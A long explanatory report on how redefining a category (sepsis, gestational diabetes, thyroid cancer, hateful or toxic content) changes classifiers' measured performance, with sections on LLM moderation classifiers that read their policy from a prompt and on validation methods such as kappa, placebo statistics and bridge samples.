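Changing the reading of the definition shifted a model's AUC by up to 0.06, while changing the model shifted it by 0.01 to 0.05. The decision trees did best under every reading. But the survival model under the most favourable reading (0.844) scored higher than the decision trees under the least favourable one (0.829), so someone who compared two papers without checking their definitions could choose the worse model.

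Much of the gap between the highest and lowest AUC came from differences in which patients were left in the data. Cohen and colleagues excluded anyone who developed sepsis within four hours of reaching intensive care. The "either happens" reading gives the earliest onset times, so it excluded the most people. When they applied the exclusions from that reading to all three, the gap shrank from 6.3 points to 1.2 for the neural network, from 6.4 to 1.5 for the survival model and from 4.0 to 2.2 for the decision trees. The models had apparently done well under the other readings largely because patients who become septic soon after arrival are easier to predict.

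In another test, Cohen and colleagues widened the sign of suspected infection to include cultures of samples other than blood. Every AUC fell by one to four points. One possible reason, suggested in *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, is that a more inclusive label can bring in milder cases that are harder to tell from other intensive-care patients. But the change also affects onset times and exclusions, and the team didn't report whether the added patients were milder.

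Cohen and colleagues warn that high AUCs don't make suspected infection the right definition of sepsis, or show that models using it better predict patients' true condition. They think worsening organ function is the most clinically meaningful interpretation, because organ dysfunction is the defining feature of sepsis.

### Rival definitions in one population

Sepsis-3 also has competitors. *Comparison of Sepsis Definitions as Automated Criteria* (2021) applied five definitions to 286,759 hospital stays in St. Louis:

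| Definition | Main requirement | Share of stays | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-1 | Infection with signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast heartbeat | 11.3% | 13.6% |
| Sepsis-3 | Suspected infection and a rise in SOFA | 7.5% | 18.8% |
| Billing code | A code for sepsis at discharge | 7.2% | 20.4% |
| SEP-1, used to grade American hospitals | Signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction | 4.8% | 22.5% |
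| Adult Sepsis Event, used for public health statistics | Blood culture, at least four days of antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 4.4% | 24.1% |

Broader definitions of sepsis cover more patients, but a smaller share of those patients die. Sepsis-1 identifies more than 2.5 times as many patients as Adult Sepsis Event, but those patients include less than 1.5 times as many deaths. This difference is evidence about what "septic" means under each definition, because the definitions don't treat death as a sign of sepsis. The evidence isn't wholly independent, since Adult Sepsis Event waives its requirement of four days of antibiotics for patients who die sooner. The risk of death implied by the word "septic" therefore varies greatly with the definition. Mortality alone can't show which definition is right, because a definition could produce a higher death rate just by leaving out septic patients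 who recover quickly.

The definitions also overlap less than readers might expect from their names. Sepsis-3 covered 21,550 stays and Adult Sepsis Event covered 12,494, but only 7,763 met both. A hospital that switched from Sepsis-3 to Adult Sepsis Event would drop 13,787 cases and add 4,731.

### One unchanged model under three definitions

Cohen and colleagues retrained their models for each definition. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) instead kept one model fixed and changed the labels. The model came from Epic, a hospital software supplier, and 78 healthcare organisations were using this version by May 2025. The researchers trained it on Sepsis-3 labels from their own hospitals in the northeastern United States. It then scored patients every 15 minutes during 198,494 later visits, and staff did not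 see the scores.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| AUC, all visits | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AUC, patients admitted through the emergency department | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Precision at a threshold that balances missed cases and false alarms | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning before onset | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

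The AUC was highest for SEP-1, although the model wasn't trained on it. This may be because SEP-1 relies on signs of inflammation such as an abnormal temperature or heart rate, and the model's features include vital signs. Dutta and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Precision was highest for Sepsis-3, which was also the most common of the three outcomes. Compared with flagging patients at random, the model was about 3.9 times as precise for Sepsis-3, 5.7 times for SEP-1 and 3.0 times for Adult Sepsis Event. The overall AUCs are also inflated because about two-thirds of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. Among admitted patients, the model ranked cases less well and its performance depended more on the definition.

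These all measure performance. The researchers read 35 patients' records to check that their software applied the definitions correctly, not to decide which definition best identified sepsis. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, a review that pooled results from many models, found higher AUCs with billing-code labels and advises readers to treat the definitions as different prediction targets. Billing codes correspond to a later stage, when clinicians have confirmed the illness, so the higher AUCs may reflect an easier task.

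### Equal AUCs for different patients

Two models can perform equally well even when they are trained to identify different groups of patients. In *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance*, Chaganti, Singh and colleagues (2025) labelled emergency patients under both Sepsis-3 and Adult Sepsis Event and trained a neural network on each set of labels. Both networks had an AUC of 0.88, but only 5,308 (52%) of the 10,175 patients who were positive under Sepsis-3 were also positive under Adult Sepsis Event.

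The networks also relied on different features. Calcium was among the top three for both, but the other two were creatinine and platelets for Sepsis-3, and glucose and bicarbonate for Adult Sepsis Event. Creatinine and platelets are used to calculate SOFA, so the Sepsis-3 network was partly predicting its label from measurements that help define it.

The researchers used billing codes to compare the patients' other diagnoses. Infections and sudden organ failure were more common among patients who met both definitions, while long-standing kidney and liver disease, clotting disorders and bleeding were more common among those who met only Sepsis-3. The labelling method helps explain this difference because it assumed that a patient's organs had been healthy before admission unless the record showed otherwise, so old kidney damage could look like a sudden decline. Sepsis-3 also accepts weaker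 evidence of infection. Billing codes are imperfect, but they suggest that many of the patients who met only Sepsis-3 had something other than sepsis.

Chaganti and colleagues also trained a "consensus" model on both labels combined, and it reached an AUC of 0.90. They tested this model against the combined label, so its higher AUC doesn't show that it finds sepsis better than the other two models.

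### Billing codes and laboratory rules

A label's meaning can change without a new definition if staff change how they record a disease. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, looked for changes over time at two German hospitals. They trained models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury on data up to 2017 or 2018, then tested them on each following year until 2021.

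No model's AUC changed significantly. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium at one hospital, and slightly for sepsis at the other, but not for kidney injury at either. The labels for sepsis and delirium came from the diagnosis codes that staff assign at discharge, while those for kidney injury came from a fixed rule applied to laboratory results. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suggest that this difference explains the pattern, because coding policies change more often than laboratory rules, but they didn't test this. They tested two other explanations by shrinking the kidney data and by making kidney injury as rare as delirium, and neither change shifted calibration.

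The history of the codes gives the hypothesis some support. Recorded delirium had risen in earlier years as staff tried to recognise it, and the researchers excluded some of those years because they suspected mislabelling. But at the hospital with the clearer shift, the share of patients flagged for sepsis rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share with a sepsis code was 1.7% in both years. A change in coding can't alter a fixed model's flags, so the inputs must have changed as well. The researchers think longer records with more observations probably caused the extra alerts. They found no significant loss in the models' usefulness for clinical decisions.

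### Lower thresholds for gestational diabetes

Gestational diabetes is high blood sugar that develops during pregnancy. Doctors diagnose it by measuring a woman's blood sugar before and after she drinks a glucose solution. In 2010 an international panel proposed lower diagnostic thresholds, and the World Health Organization adopted them in 2013. Many women with moderately raised blood sugar, whom doctors would previously have considered healthy, now met the definition of the disease.

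Kotzaeridi, Blätter and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of early risk assessment tools*, tested fifteen published models on 1,132 pregnant women in Vienna. The models predict gestational diabetes from facts available early in pregnancy, such as age, weight and family history, and some also use blood tests. Under the new criteria, 239 of the women (21.1%) developed the disease.

The AUCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.77. Two Dutch studies that used older criteria had found similar ranges, 0.67 to 0.78 and 0.68 to 0.75. The comparison is rough because the studies didn't test exactly the same models, but it fits the expectation that a model's ranking often stays about as accurate when an authority lowers a cut-off.

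Calibration was much worse. The researchers could check it for nine models:

- Five underestimated the risk. In the data used to build four of these, only 2.4% to 8.7% of women had the disease.
- Two had good calibration. Their developers had used the new criteria.
- Two overestimated the risk. One came from a study of women who already had risk factors, and the other from a study that tested such women repeatedly from early pregnancy.

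Recalibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to fit new data, gave six of the nine models acceptable or nearly perfect calibration. The other three still overestimated risk in places.

Besides using different thresholds, the studies tested different groups of women. The Vienna researchers tested every woman, whereas the Dutch ones tested only women with risk factors and found the disease in 2.4% and 4.9% of their participants. In one of the Dutch studies, nearly all the models overestimated the risk. Kotzaeridi and colleagues didn't diagnose the Vienna women under the old criteria as well, so their results can't show how much of the underestimation came from the new thresholds. They also didn't compare the health of the newly included women with that of women who would have met the old criteria. The study therefore measures the models' performance but doesn't show whether a diagnosis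 now implies less danger to mother and baby.

### A tumour that stopped being a cancer

Medical definitions can also be narrowed. *Nomenclature Revision for Encapsulated Follicular Variant of Papillary Thyroid Carcinoma* (2016) proposed that one type of thyroid tumour should no longer be called a cancer. The tumour sits inside a capsule and hasn't invaded the tissue around it. Its new name is "noninvasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features", or NIFTP. The aim was to spare patients the distress and overtreatment that can follow a cancer diagnosis.

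The case for the change rested on patient outcomes. *Thyroseq v3, Afirma GSC, and microRNA Panels Versus Previous Molecular Tests* (Silaghi, Lozovanu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the original study found no adverse outcomes among 109 people with these tumours. Later studies reported that about 5% had spread to the lymph nodes and about 1% to the lungs, but most groups of patients with long follow-up didn't confirm this. If "cancer" is meant to identify tumours that are likely to spread, the old definition included many that weren't.

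The change affected genetic tests that doctors were already using. When cells taken from a thyroid lump with a needle look neither clearly benign nor clearly malignant, a test called Afirma can measure the activity of 167 genes and report the lump as benign or suspicious. Its developers designed it when NIFTP still counted as cancer. *The impact of noninvasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features* (2017) examined 384 tested samples and identified which of the surgically removed tumours were NIFTP. With NIFTP no longer counted as cancer, the precision of a suspicious result (its positive predictive value) fell from 42% to 24% in the larger group of samples. In the smaller group, whose cells looked more like a particular kind of tumour, it fell from 23% to 13%.

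The test and its results did not change. In the larger group, 18 of the 42 cancers in every 100 suspicious results were reclassified as NIFTP. Narrowing the category in this way lowered precision, just as widening a category raises it. *Thyroid Nodule Molecular Testing* describes a study in which the precision of another test, ThyroSeq v2, fell from 42% to 33%.

That review also reports that the reliability of Afirma's *benign* results fell from 96% to 81% in another group of patients. Reclassification alone can't have caused this drop, because when some tumours stop counting as cancer, the share of benign results that are correct can only rise or stay the same. The figures must therefore reflect some other difference or a mistake.

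A test loses more precision where pathologists diagnose NIFTP more often. NIFTP accounted for 174 of 756 papillary thyroid cancers (23%) in a study summarised by Clinical Thyroidology for the Public. *Preoperative assessment of NIFTP clinicopathological characteristics and its impact on avoiding overtreatment* reports that a later analysis of many studies put the figure at 9.1%, and that rates are lower in Asia, mainly because pathologists there apply the criteria differently. The same suspicious result can therefore mean a different chance of cancer in different hospitals.

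What a suspicious result means affects how much of the thyroid surgeons remove. In the 2017 study, 68% of patients with a suspicious result in the larger group had the whole thyroid removed, compared with 49% of similar patients before the hospital adopted the test. Many of these surgeons were presumably working under the old definition. A surgeon who still treats a suspicious result as a 42% chance of cancer, when it is now 24%, may remove a whole thyroid unnecessarily.

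The developers of ThyroSeq's next version kept the broader category as their target. *Performance of a Multigene Genomic Classifier in Thyroid Nodules With Indeterminate Cytology* evaluated how well that version separated benign lumps from "cancer and NIFTP" together. This choice was practical because a needle sample doesn't show whether a tumour has broken through its capsule, so pathologists can identify NIFTP only after surgery. The combined category is useful for deciding whether to operate at all, but the surgeon can't tell from a positive result how likely the patient is to have cancer.

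## Classifiers that read their definition from a prompt

To update the Afirma test after pathologists stopped calling NIFTP a cancer, its developers would have had to relabel tissue samples and fit the formula again. Developers can update some newer classifiers for text and images by rewording a written definition. They build these classifiers from large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and give the model the definition along with each item it classifies.

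### From labelled examples to written rules

Social media platforms have usually trained their classifiers on posts that annotators labelled under written guidelines. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from the labels. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-as-Prompt* that when the guidelines change, relabelling the old data is often impractical.

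*Tackling Concept Shift in Text Classification using Entailment-style Modeling* (Roychowdhury, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier design that reduced relabelling by turning classification into *entailment*, the task of judging whether one text supports another. Such a model might judge, for example, whether an email supports the statement "the customer is complaining about a delivery". After a change of definition, the classifier still needed new data, but much less of it. In practice the method saved 75% of labelling costs.

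Palla and colleagues at Spotify use the name *policy-as-prompt* for a design in which a language model classifies items using a platform's policy, which is included in its *prompt*, the text it receives as input. An ordinary classifier calculates f(x) from an item's features x, while this one calculates f(x, P), where P is the text of the policy. A category can therefore be redefined by replacing P, without relabelling training data or changing the model.

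Several developers have since built smaller models for this purpose. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and an item and produces a verdict with its reasoning. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a model that takes a question in ordinary language and returns a score. *SingGuard* (2026) specifies that a model following a policy must enforce a newly added rule and may label a harmful item "safe" if no current rule covers it.

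A language model has already learned what people usually call hateful, which may differ from the policy's definition. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) tried to keep their model from relying on that prior understanding by training it on contradictory policies. The same post had opposite labels under different policies, so the model could label it correctly under both only by using the policy's text.

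### What an edit saves

The most obvious advantage is speed. OpenAI reports that Safety Reasoner, its internal tool of this kind, lets it change a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. When OpenAI launches a new AI model, it often starts with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks. A platform can also write a rule for a new kind of harm before it has enough examples to train a classifier. Anyone with access to the prompt can read the definition, whereas the owners of an ordinary classifier have to look for it in old guidelines and labels.

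Putting the definition in the prompt can also make a redefinition easier to notice. Monitoring software can't detect a redefinition that changes neither the items nor their scores, but editing the prompt can change the scores, which the software may then detect. If an authority changes its rule and nobody edits the prompt, the redefinition is as hard to detect as before.

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate, and that reasoning about a policy takes more time and computing power. It therefore uses small, fast classifiers to decide which items Safety Reasoner should examine.

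If a fast classifier selects which posts reach the model that reads the policy, a wider definition could fail to catch the cases it was meant to add. Suppose a platform widens "self-harm" to include extreme dieting, but its fast classifier was trained on posts about other kinds of self-injury. The classifier might never send posts about dieting to the model that has the new policy.

### Adding three groups to a hate speech policy

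In *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025), Willats, Pennington and colleagues tested whether editing a policy can widen a category. They work for Contextual AI, whose system they tested. For each post, the system looks up relevant passages of a hate speech policy and gives them to a language model.

The researchers added three groups to the policy's list of protected identities: Trump voters, homeless people and furries, who identify with animal characters. They used templates to create 460 test sentences about each group, 354 of them hateful. The table gives the *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The other three classifiers kept their fixed definitions, and their scores cover only their hate categories.

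| Classifier | F1, original groups | F1, added groups |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual AI, with edited policy | 0.988 | 0.972 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.996 | 0.923 |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 0.887 | 0.420 |
| Google's Perspective | 0.851 | 0.143 |

The comparison doesn't show how much the edit helped, because OpenAI's classifier also did well on the new groups without an edit. A further test gives better evidence that the system's verdicts followed the text of the prompt, at least for the sentences tested. The researchers removed one group at a time from the list and ran the system again. It then flagged at most 13 of the 460 sentences about the removed group. When Trump voters were on the list, it had flagged 333 of the 354 hateful sentences about them.

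The edits also changed some verdicts on core cases, which should have stayed the same. Attacks on Trump voters were hateful under all of these versions, but the share the system caught fell from 94% to 86% when furries were taken off the list, and to 85% when homeless people were.

Part of this could be variation between runs. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta found that nine leading models changed 2–9% of their verdicts on average after trivial edits, such as repeating a question or reordering arguments. But they chose items likely to leave models uncertain, and most of the template sentences are much clearer. Willats and colleagues suspect the cause is overlapping definitions or terms in the policy.

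Adding a name to a list of targets is also an easy change for a model to follow. If a platform instead widened what counts as an attack, it would leave more to the model's judgement.

### Two small models under a stricter policy

*Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026) examined what happens when a new policy conflicts with a model's existing decisions. It tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have 7 to 8 billion *parameters* (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model first classified 500 health claims and 500 tweets as "remove" or "allow" without any policy.

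Barreto and colleagues then gave the models a stricter policy, which widened the category of content to remove. For health, it covered any claim without clear support from mainstream medicine. For tweets, it covered slurs, derogatory language and anything that could be considered offensive. Of the items each model had first allowed, they measured the share it still allowed, which they call *alignment inertia*. They also *fine-tuned* the models, or trained them further, on up to 1,500 examples labelled under the new policy.

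| Model and items | Items first allowed | Still allowed with the new policy in the prompt | Still allowed after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, health claims | 343 | 89.8% | 54.8% |
| Mistral, health claims | 190 | 32.6% | 50.5% |
| Llama, tweets | 127 | 52.0% | 78.7% |
| Mistral, tweets | 86 | 41.9% | 88.4% |

By the study's count, the models seem to have ignored much of the new policy, and fine-tuning seems to have made this worse in three of the four cases. But the study's appendix shows that, under the stricter policy, the researchers still assigned "allow" to true health claims and to tweets that were neither hateful nor offensive. A model that kept allowing these items was following the policy but was counted as resisting it.

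For Llama's tweets, the published percentages are detailed enough to work out the numbers:

| Tweets Llama first allowed | Number | Correct decision under the new policy | Changed to "remove" by the prompt | Changed to "remove" after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 4 | Remove | 3 | 3 |
| Offensive | 24 | Remove | 21 | 19 |
| Neither | 99 | Allow | 37 | 5 |

With the new policy in its prompt, Llama changed 24 of the 28 decisions that the policy required it to change, so its inertia on these tweets was 14%, not 52%. It also removed 37 tweets that it should have left up. Fine-tuning reduced these wrong removals to five and lost only two correct ones. The result that Barreto and colleagues describe as a paradoxical failure was therefore mostly an improvement. Mistral correctly changed 13 of 14 decisions with the prompt alone, but also removed about half of the harmless tweets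 it had first allowed.

The health claims provide stronger evidence of inertia. Of the claims Llama had first allowed, it removed only 17% of the false ones and 16% of the partly false ones under the new policy. Mistral removed 83% of the false claims, but also 63% of the true ones. The study counts both as successes, though Mistral may just have become more likely to remove any claim.

All four inertia figures for the prompt are therefore upper bounds if the researchers assigned the right decisions. That is uncertain, because they converted existing labels into "remove" and "allow", and nobody judged the items under the new wording. For example, a true health claim may lack clear mainstream support, and under the policies the models also had to remove an item when in doubt. The appendix gives a single no-policy prompt for both domains, which contains the words "health claim". If the researchers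 used that wording for tweets too, the models' first decisions may not reflect how they normally treat hateful posts.

### Larger models and longer policies

Both of those models are small and old by 2026 standards. Tests suggest that larger models can apply much of a written policy but still make many mistakes when the policy is complicated.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models on 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each paired with three versions of a policy. Each model had to list every rule the conversation broke. GPT-5.5 produced exactly the right list in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent of each other, and in 35.3% when some rules created exceptions or extra conditions for others. When the policy used invented concepts, the figure fell to 12.9%.

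An exact match is a demanding standard, since a typical conversation broke five to seven rules out of 16 to 33. GPT-5.5 missed or wrongly added 10%, 15% and 31% of the rules that appeared on either its list or the correct one. The later policies were also longer, and a different AI model wrote each version, so the drop in exact matches has more than one possible cause. Some of GPT-5.5's errors came from matching words instead of applying the rule. For example, it could count a statement as the chatbot's own view when the chatbot had only reported or denied it.

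The invented concepts show how well a model can learn a definition it has not seen before. Widening "hateful" is a different task because the model already associates the word with a meaning, which should help it classify the core cases but may cause errors on the added ones.

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested models on real posts from the social network Bluesky. They gave the models several versions of Bluesky's policy, from short descriptions of each label to a full text with reasons and detailed rules. With only the short descriptions, the models flagged far more posts than human annotators did. The detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags, which suggests that the models had applied a broader definition of their own where the short descriptions left gaps.

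With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67 on randomly chosen posts, while GPT-5.6 had 0.31 and 0.58. These figures are rough because the annotators judged only about 27 of the 1,000 posts to be in violation. Bluesky's own system had perfect precision but found only 12% of the violations.

A model built to accept any policy may still apply it poorly. Shieldstral's developers report an F1 of 0.913 on a test with fine-grained categories. But when Majumdar and colleagues gave it Bluesky's policy, it flagged 34% of the random posts, even though fewer than 3% of those random posts broke the rules.

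None of these comparisons shows what happens when a platform replaces one policy with another. Majumdar and colleagues found that 95–96% of a model's predictions stayed the same across the versions they tried, which all described the same policy. They call the effect of real policy changes an open question.

### Policy changes at OpenAI and Twitter

Companies have published little about how their classifiers' verdicts change with their policies. In October 2025 OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on labelled texts it had released in 2022. At least one of its policies had changed since then, so OpenAI had to adapt that policy for the test, according to its *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). Otherwise, a model that correctly followed the newer policy could have been marked wrong for disagreeing with labels made under the older one.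 OpenAI doesn't name the policy or say how many verdicts the change affected.

Enforcement can depart far from a written definition even without a language model, as it did on Twitter. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to label 540,000 tweets posted on 21 September 2022, using Twitter's own policy on hateful conduct. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter changed owners during those months, so the figure reflects enforcement under both.

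Tonneau and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of human reviewers. Language models could make enforcement cheaper, but GPT-5.1 found most of the hateful tweets only by also flagging a great many that weren't hateful. Such errors are hard to avoid when only about 3 tweets in 1,000 are hateful.

### The definition given and the definition applied

With policy-as-prompt, the policy text is easy to find, but the definition the model applies has to be inferred from its verdicts. The reasoning a model outputs with a verdict doesn't reliably show that definition. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include language that doesn't reflect the policy it was given.

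Even edits that aren't meant to change the definition can change verdicts. Palla and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, several wordings of one policy and had it classify requests to a music service. A version with altered punctuation and a more concise version had almost the same accuracy, 78.90% and 78.97%, but produced different verdicts on some requests. Palla and colleagues propose tracing such changes with a "prompt genealogy", a log of every edit and the reason for it.

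The prompt may leave out part of a platform's definition. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so Majumdar and colleagues had to supply detailed rules from Hive, a company whose software applies some of Bluesky's labels. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation also depends on deliberation, appeals and a community's values. If moderators settle hard cases on appeal and nobody adds the decisions to the policy, the model doesn't receive that part of the rule.

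The definition a model applies can also change while its wording stays the same. Majumdar and colleagues gave Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 the same full policy. Qwen often labelled posts "safe" that Gemma had labelled "rude", and it cited the policy's exceptions more often. Two of the researchers compared the models' conflicting decisions and often disagreed about which was better, so the policy may not be specific enough to decide these cases. If a platform replaced Gemma with Qwen, "rude" would cover fewer posts in practice, and the change would not appear in a log of prompt edits.

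## How validation can detect a changed meaning

A platform that replaced Gemma with Qwen could run both models on the same posts, compare the results, and discover that "rude" now covered fewer of them. Routine checks usually test a classifier against a single set of labels instead, and it can do well on such a test even after its category has changed.

### Checks that a changed classifier passes

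In the invented population of a million, the army's retrained model finds 7,000 of the 10,000 core cases, down from 8,000 with the old model, and 18,000 of the 30,000 added cases. If the army tests both models against the new labels, the retrained model classifies 97.5% of people correctly, up from 96.6% with the old model. This percentage is the model's accuracy.

Accuracy is a weak measure here, because a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 96% of people. A more careful inspector might use *Cohen's kappa*, which allows for agreement by chance:

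κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement the army would expect if the model flagged the same number of people at random. For the retrained model, kappa is (0.9754 − 0.9282) / (1 − 0.9282) = 0.66. The old model's kappa was 0.62 against the old labels and is 0.38 against the new ones, so the retrained model looks better in both comparisons.

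The inspector could also draw 400 flagged people at random and ask analysts whether each is a member under the new rule. About 289 would be, a precision of 72%. Like the reported "90 percent" check of Lavender, this figure doesn't show what kind of member the model flags.

These results depend only on how many members the model flags (25,000) and how many outsiders it flags (9,600). A model that flagged all 10,000 core cases and 15,000 added ones would get the same accuracy, kappa and precision as a model that flagged 25,000 added cases and no core cases.

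*Coverage Hides Churn* (2026) describes a similar failure to detect changes in image classifiers that give each picture a set of possible labels. Developers check these classifiers' *coverage*, which is how often the set includes the true label. When developers added new labels and recalibrated, the coverage guarantee still held, but at least one decision about an old label changed on 53–90% of new images.

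### A false link between "you" and toxicity

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) shows how much a measure of overall agreement can miss in real data. Earlier researchers had reported that online conversations become more toxic as they get longer and deeper. Most measured toxicity with Perspective, a free classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Yue and Vance asked whether language models, which are likely to replace Perspective, would give the same results as human raters.

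The study used 1,251,487 comments from news sites, in 270,967 reply threads. Most comments had four human raters, who saw each comment on its own. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic, and 7.6% of comments met this threshold. The main model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, answered the same question as the raters. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled a sample of about 60,000 comments.

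| Labeller | Flags among non-toxic comments without "you" | Flags among non-toxic comments with four or more | Change in toxicity per level of reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human rater | 5.9% | 10.0% | −0.08 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% | +0.93 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% | +1.24 points |

"You" and related words such as "your" become more common deeper in a thread, because people there are answering each other. At least one of these words appears in 23% of non-toxic comments that start a thread and in 61% of non-toxic comments six or more replies down. A model that wrongly treats these words as signs of toxicity will therefore show toxicity rising with depth. According to the majority of human raters, it falls slightly, by 0.12 percentage points per level.

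To test whether the word "you" caused the gap between the models' results and the raters', Yue and Vance changed it to "they" throughout the smaller sample and had the models label the comments again. This removed 67% of the gap for Haiku. Among comments with the same number of such words, the gap disappeared.

Three changes meant to improve the labels increased the distortion: telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic, showing it the comment being answered, and letting it reason at length. The distortion shrank by about two-thirds when the researchers asked Haiku for a rating from 0 to 100 and flagged only as many comments as the raters had.

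Two findings make it less likely that the models were detecting real rudeness that the raters missed. The pattern was just as strong among comments in which no rater had found anything wrong. Haiku flagged 8.3% of those without "you" and 42.9% of those with four or more. Other raters, who did see the comment being answered, found no rise in toxicity with depth either.

In effect, the models apply a wider definition of "toxic" than the raters do, and many of the extra comments they label toxic address someone. Nobody chose this definition, and the prompt doesn't state it.

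### Why high agreement leaves a conclusion open

Haiku's kappa was only about 0.25, so an ordinary check would have raised doubts about it. But Yue and Vance prove that even a very high kappa would not protect the conclusion about depth. The argument has three steps:

1. Once the human labels are fixed, kappa depends only on how many toxic and how many non-toxic comments a model flags.
2. Suppose the model misses a toxic comment deep in a thread and finds one at the start. If it instead finds the deep one and misses the other, both counts stay the same, and so does kappa.
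3. This swap makes toxicity appear to rise faster with depth. Repeating such swaps moves the result from its lowest possible value to its highest.

Even if a model has a kappa of 0.9 on the news comments and flags as many of them as the raters do, its labels could show anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. The army's model has the same problem, with core and added cases in place of shallow and deep comments.

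These are extreme cases, and real models' mistakes aren't chosen to mislead. In six of the study's seven sets of comments, labellers with a higher kappa usually caused less distortion in the result for depth. But the model that agrees best with the raters can still distort the result most, as Sonnet did (kappa 0.33) when seven language models each flagged about as many comments as the raters. Gemma 3 had a kappa of only 0.26 and no clear distortion.

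A standard correction for error rates can also enlarge a false trend. It divides the measured trend by the difference between the share of toxic comments a model flags and the share of non-toxic comments it flags. This works if errors are equally common at every depth, because such errors only flatten a trend. Haiku's errors increase with depth, so the correction raised its false trend from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level.

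### Placebo statistics and audits

Yue and Vance suggest looking for a pattern where there should be none. In a drug trial, an improvement among patients who took a dummy pill can't be due to the drug. Similarly, a *placebo statistic* for labels measures the trend with depth only among comments that humans call non-toxic. If a model's false alarms are unrelated to depth, this trend should be close to zero. It was +0.01 points per level for a single human rater and +1.02 for Haiku.

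The army could do the same with the 9,600 people its retrained model flags who fit neither definition. If the model flags doctors far more often than shopkeepers, it has probably learned a pattern that doctors share with the added cases, such as bursts of phone calls after an air strike. Precision would show only that 28% of the model's flags are wrong.

To measure the trend itself, Yue and Vance propose an audit called Threadsafe. A statistical model first predicts the human label of every comment from the language model's verdict, other classifiers' scores and the comment's place in its thread. The audit then buys human labels for a sample, favouring comments that could affect the result most and whose labels are hardest to predict. Each sampled comment contributes a correction:

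correction = (human label − prediction) / probability of being sampled

Suppose a language model predicts 0.3 for a comment, a human labels it toxic (1), and the comment had a 1 in 100 chance of being sampled. Its correction is (1 − 0.3) × 100 = 70, because it stands for 100 comments. Such a comment is drawn in one of every 100 samples on average and counts 100 times when it is drawn, so it counts once per sample on average. The corrections therefore cancel the prediction errors on average, however bad the model is.

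In simulated audits, about 95% of Threadsafe's 95% intervals contained the true value. With 1,000 human labels, the result for depth was typically accurate to within 0.54 points per level, which was enough to rule out Haiku's rise of 0.93. With 8,000 labels, it was accurate to within 0.16, which was still not enough to distinguish the raters' slight fall from no change.

### The end of Perspective

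Researchers who want to compare a language model directly with Perspective have until 31 December 2026, when the service will close, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text (*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, 2026), so comparisons on those texts will still be possible afterwards.

Perspective also shows why such comparisons are needed even when a tool keeps its name. Jigsaw sometimes retrained the model without publishing a list of changes or letting users keep the old version. Hartmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used a later version to rescore a standard collection of text openings. About 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. Because the texts were the same, the resulting 49% drop in the number labelled toxic must have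 come from changes to the tool.

The published definition also differed from the one used for labelling. Jigsaw described a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The annotators' instructions let them apply the label for rudeness alone or for the expected effect alone. This made the labelled category wider than the published one, and users who knew only the published definition could not tell this from the scores.

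### Building a bridge sample

Rescoring old texts shows that a classifier has changed, but not whether it now follows a different definition. For that, someone has to label one set of cases under both the old and the new definition, which makes it a *bridge sample*. Every case then falls into one of four groups:

| | "Yes" under the new definition | "No" under the new definition |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" under the old definition | Core case | Dropped case |
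| "No" under the old definition | Added case | Outside both |

The analysts who label the cases should see the full record but not the classifier's score. An analyst who knows that the classifier flagged someone may label a doubtful case to match, which would make the classifier look more accurate than it is. The sample should also include unflagged cases, mixed in so that the analysts cannot tell which they are.

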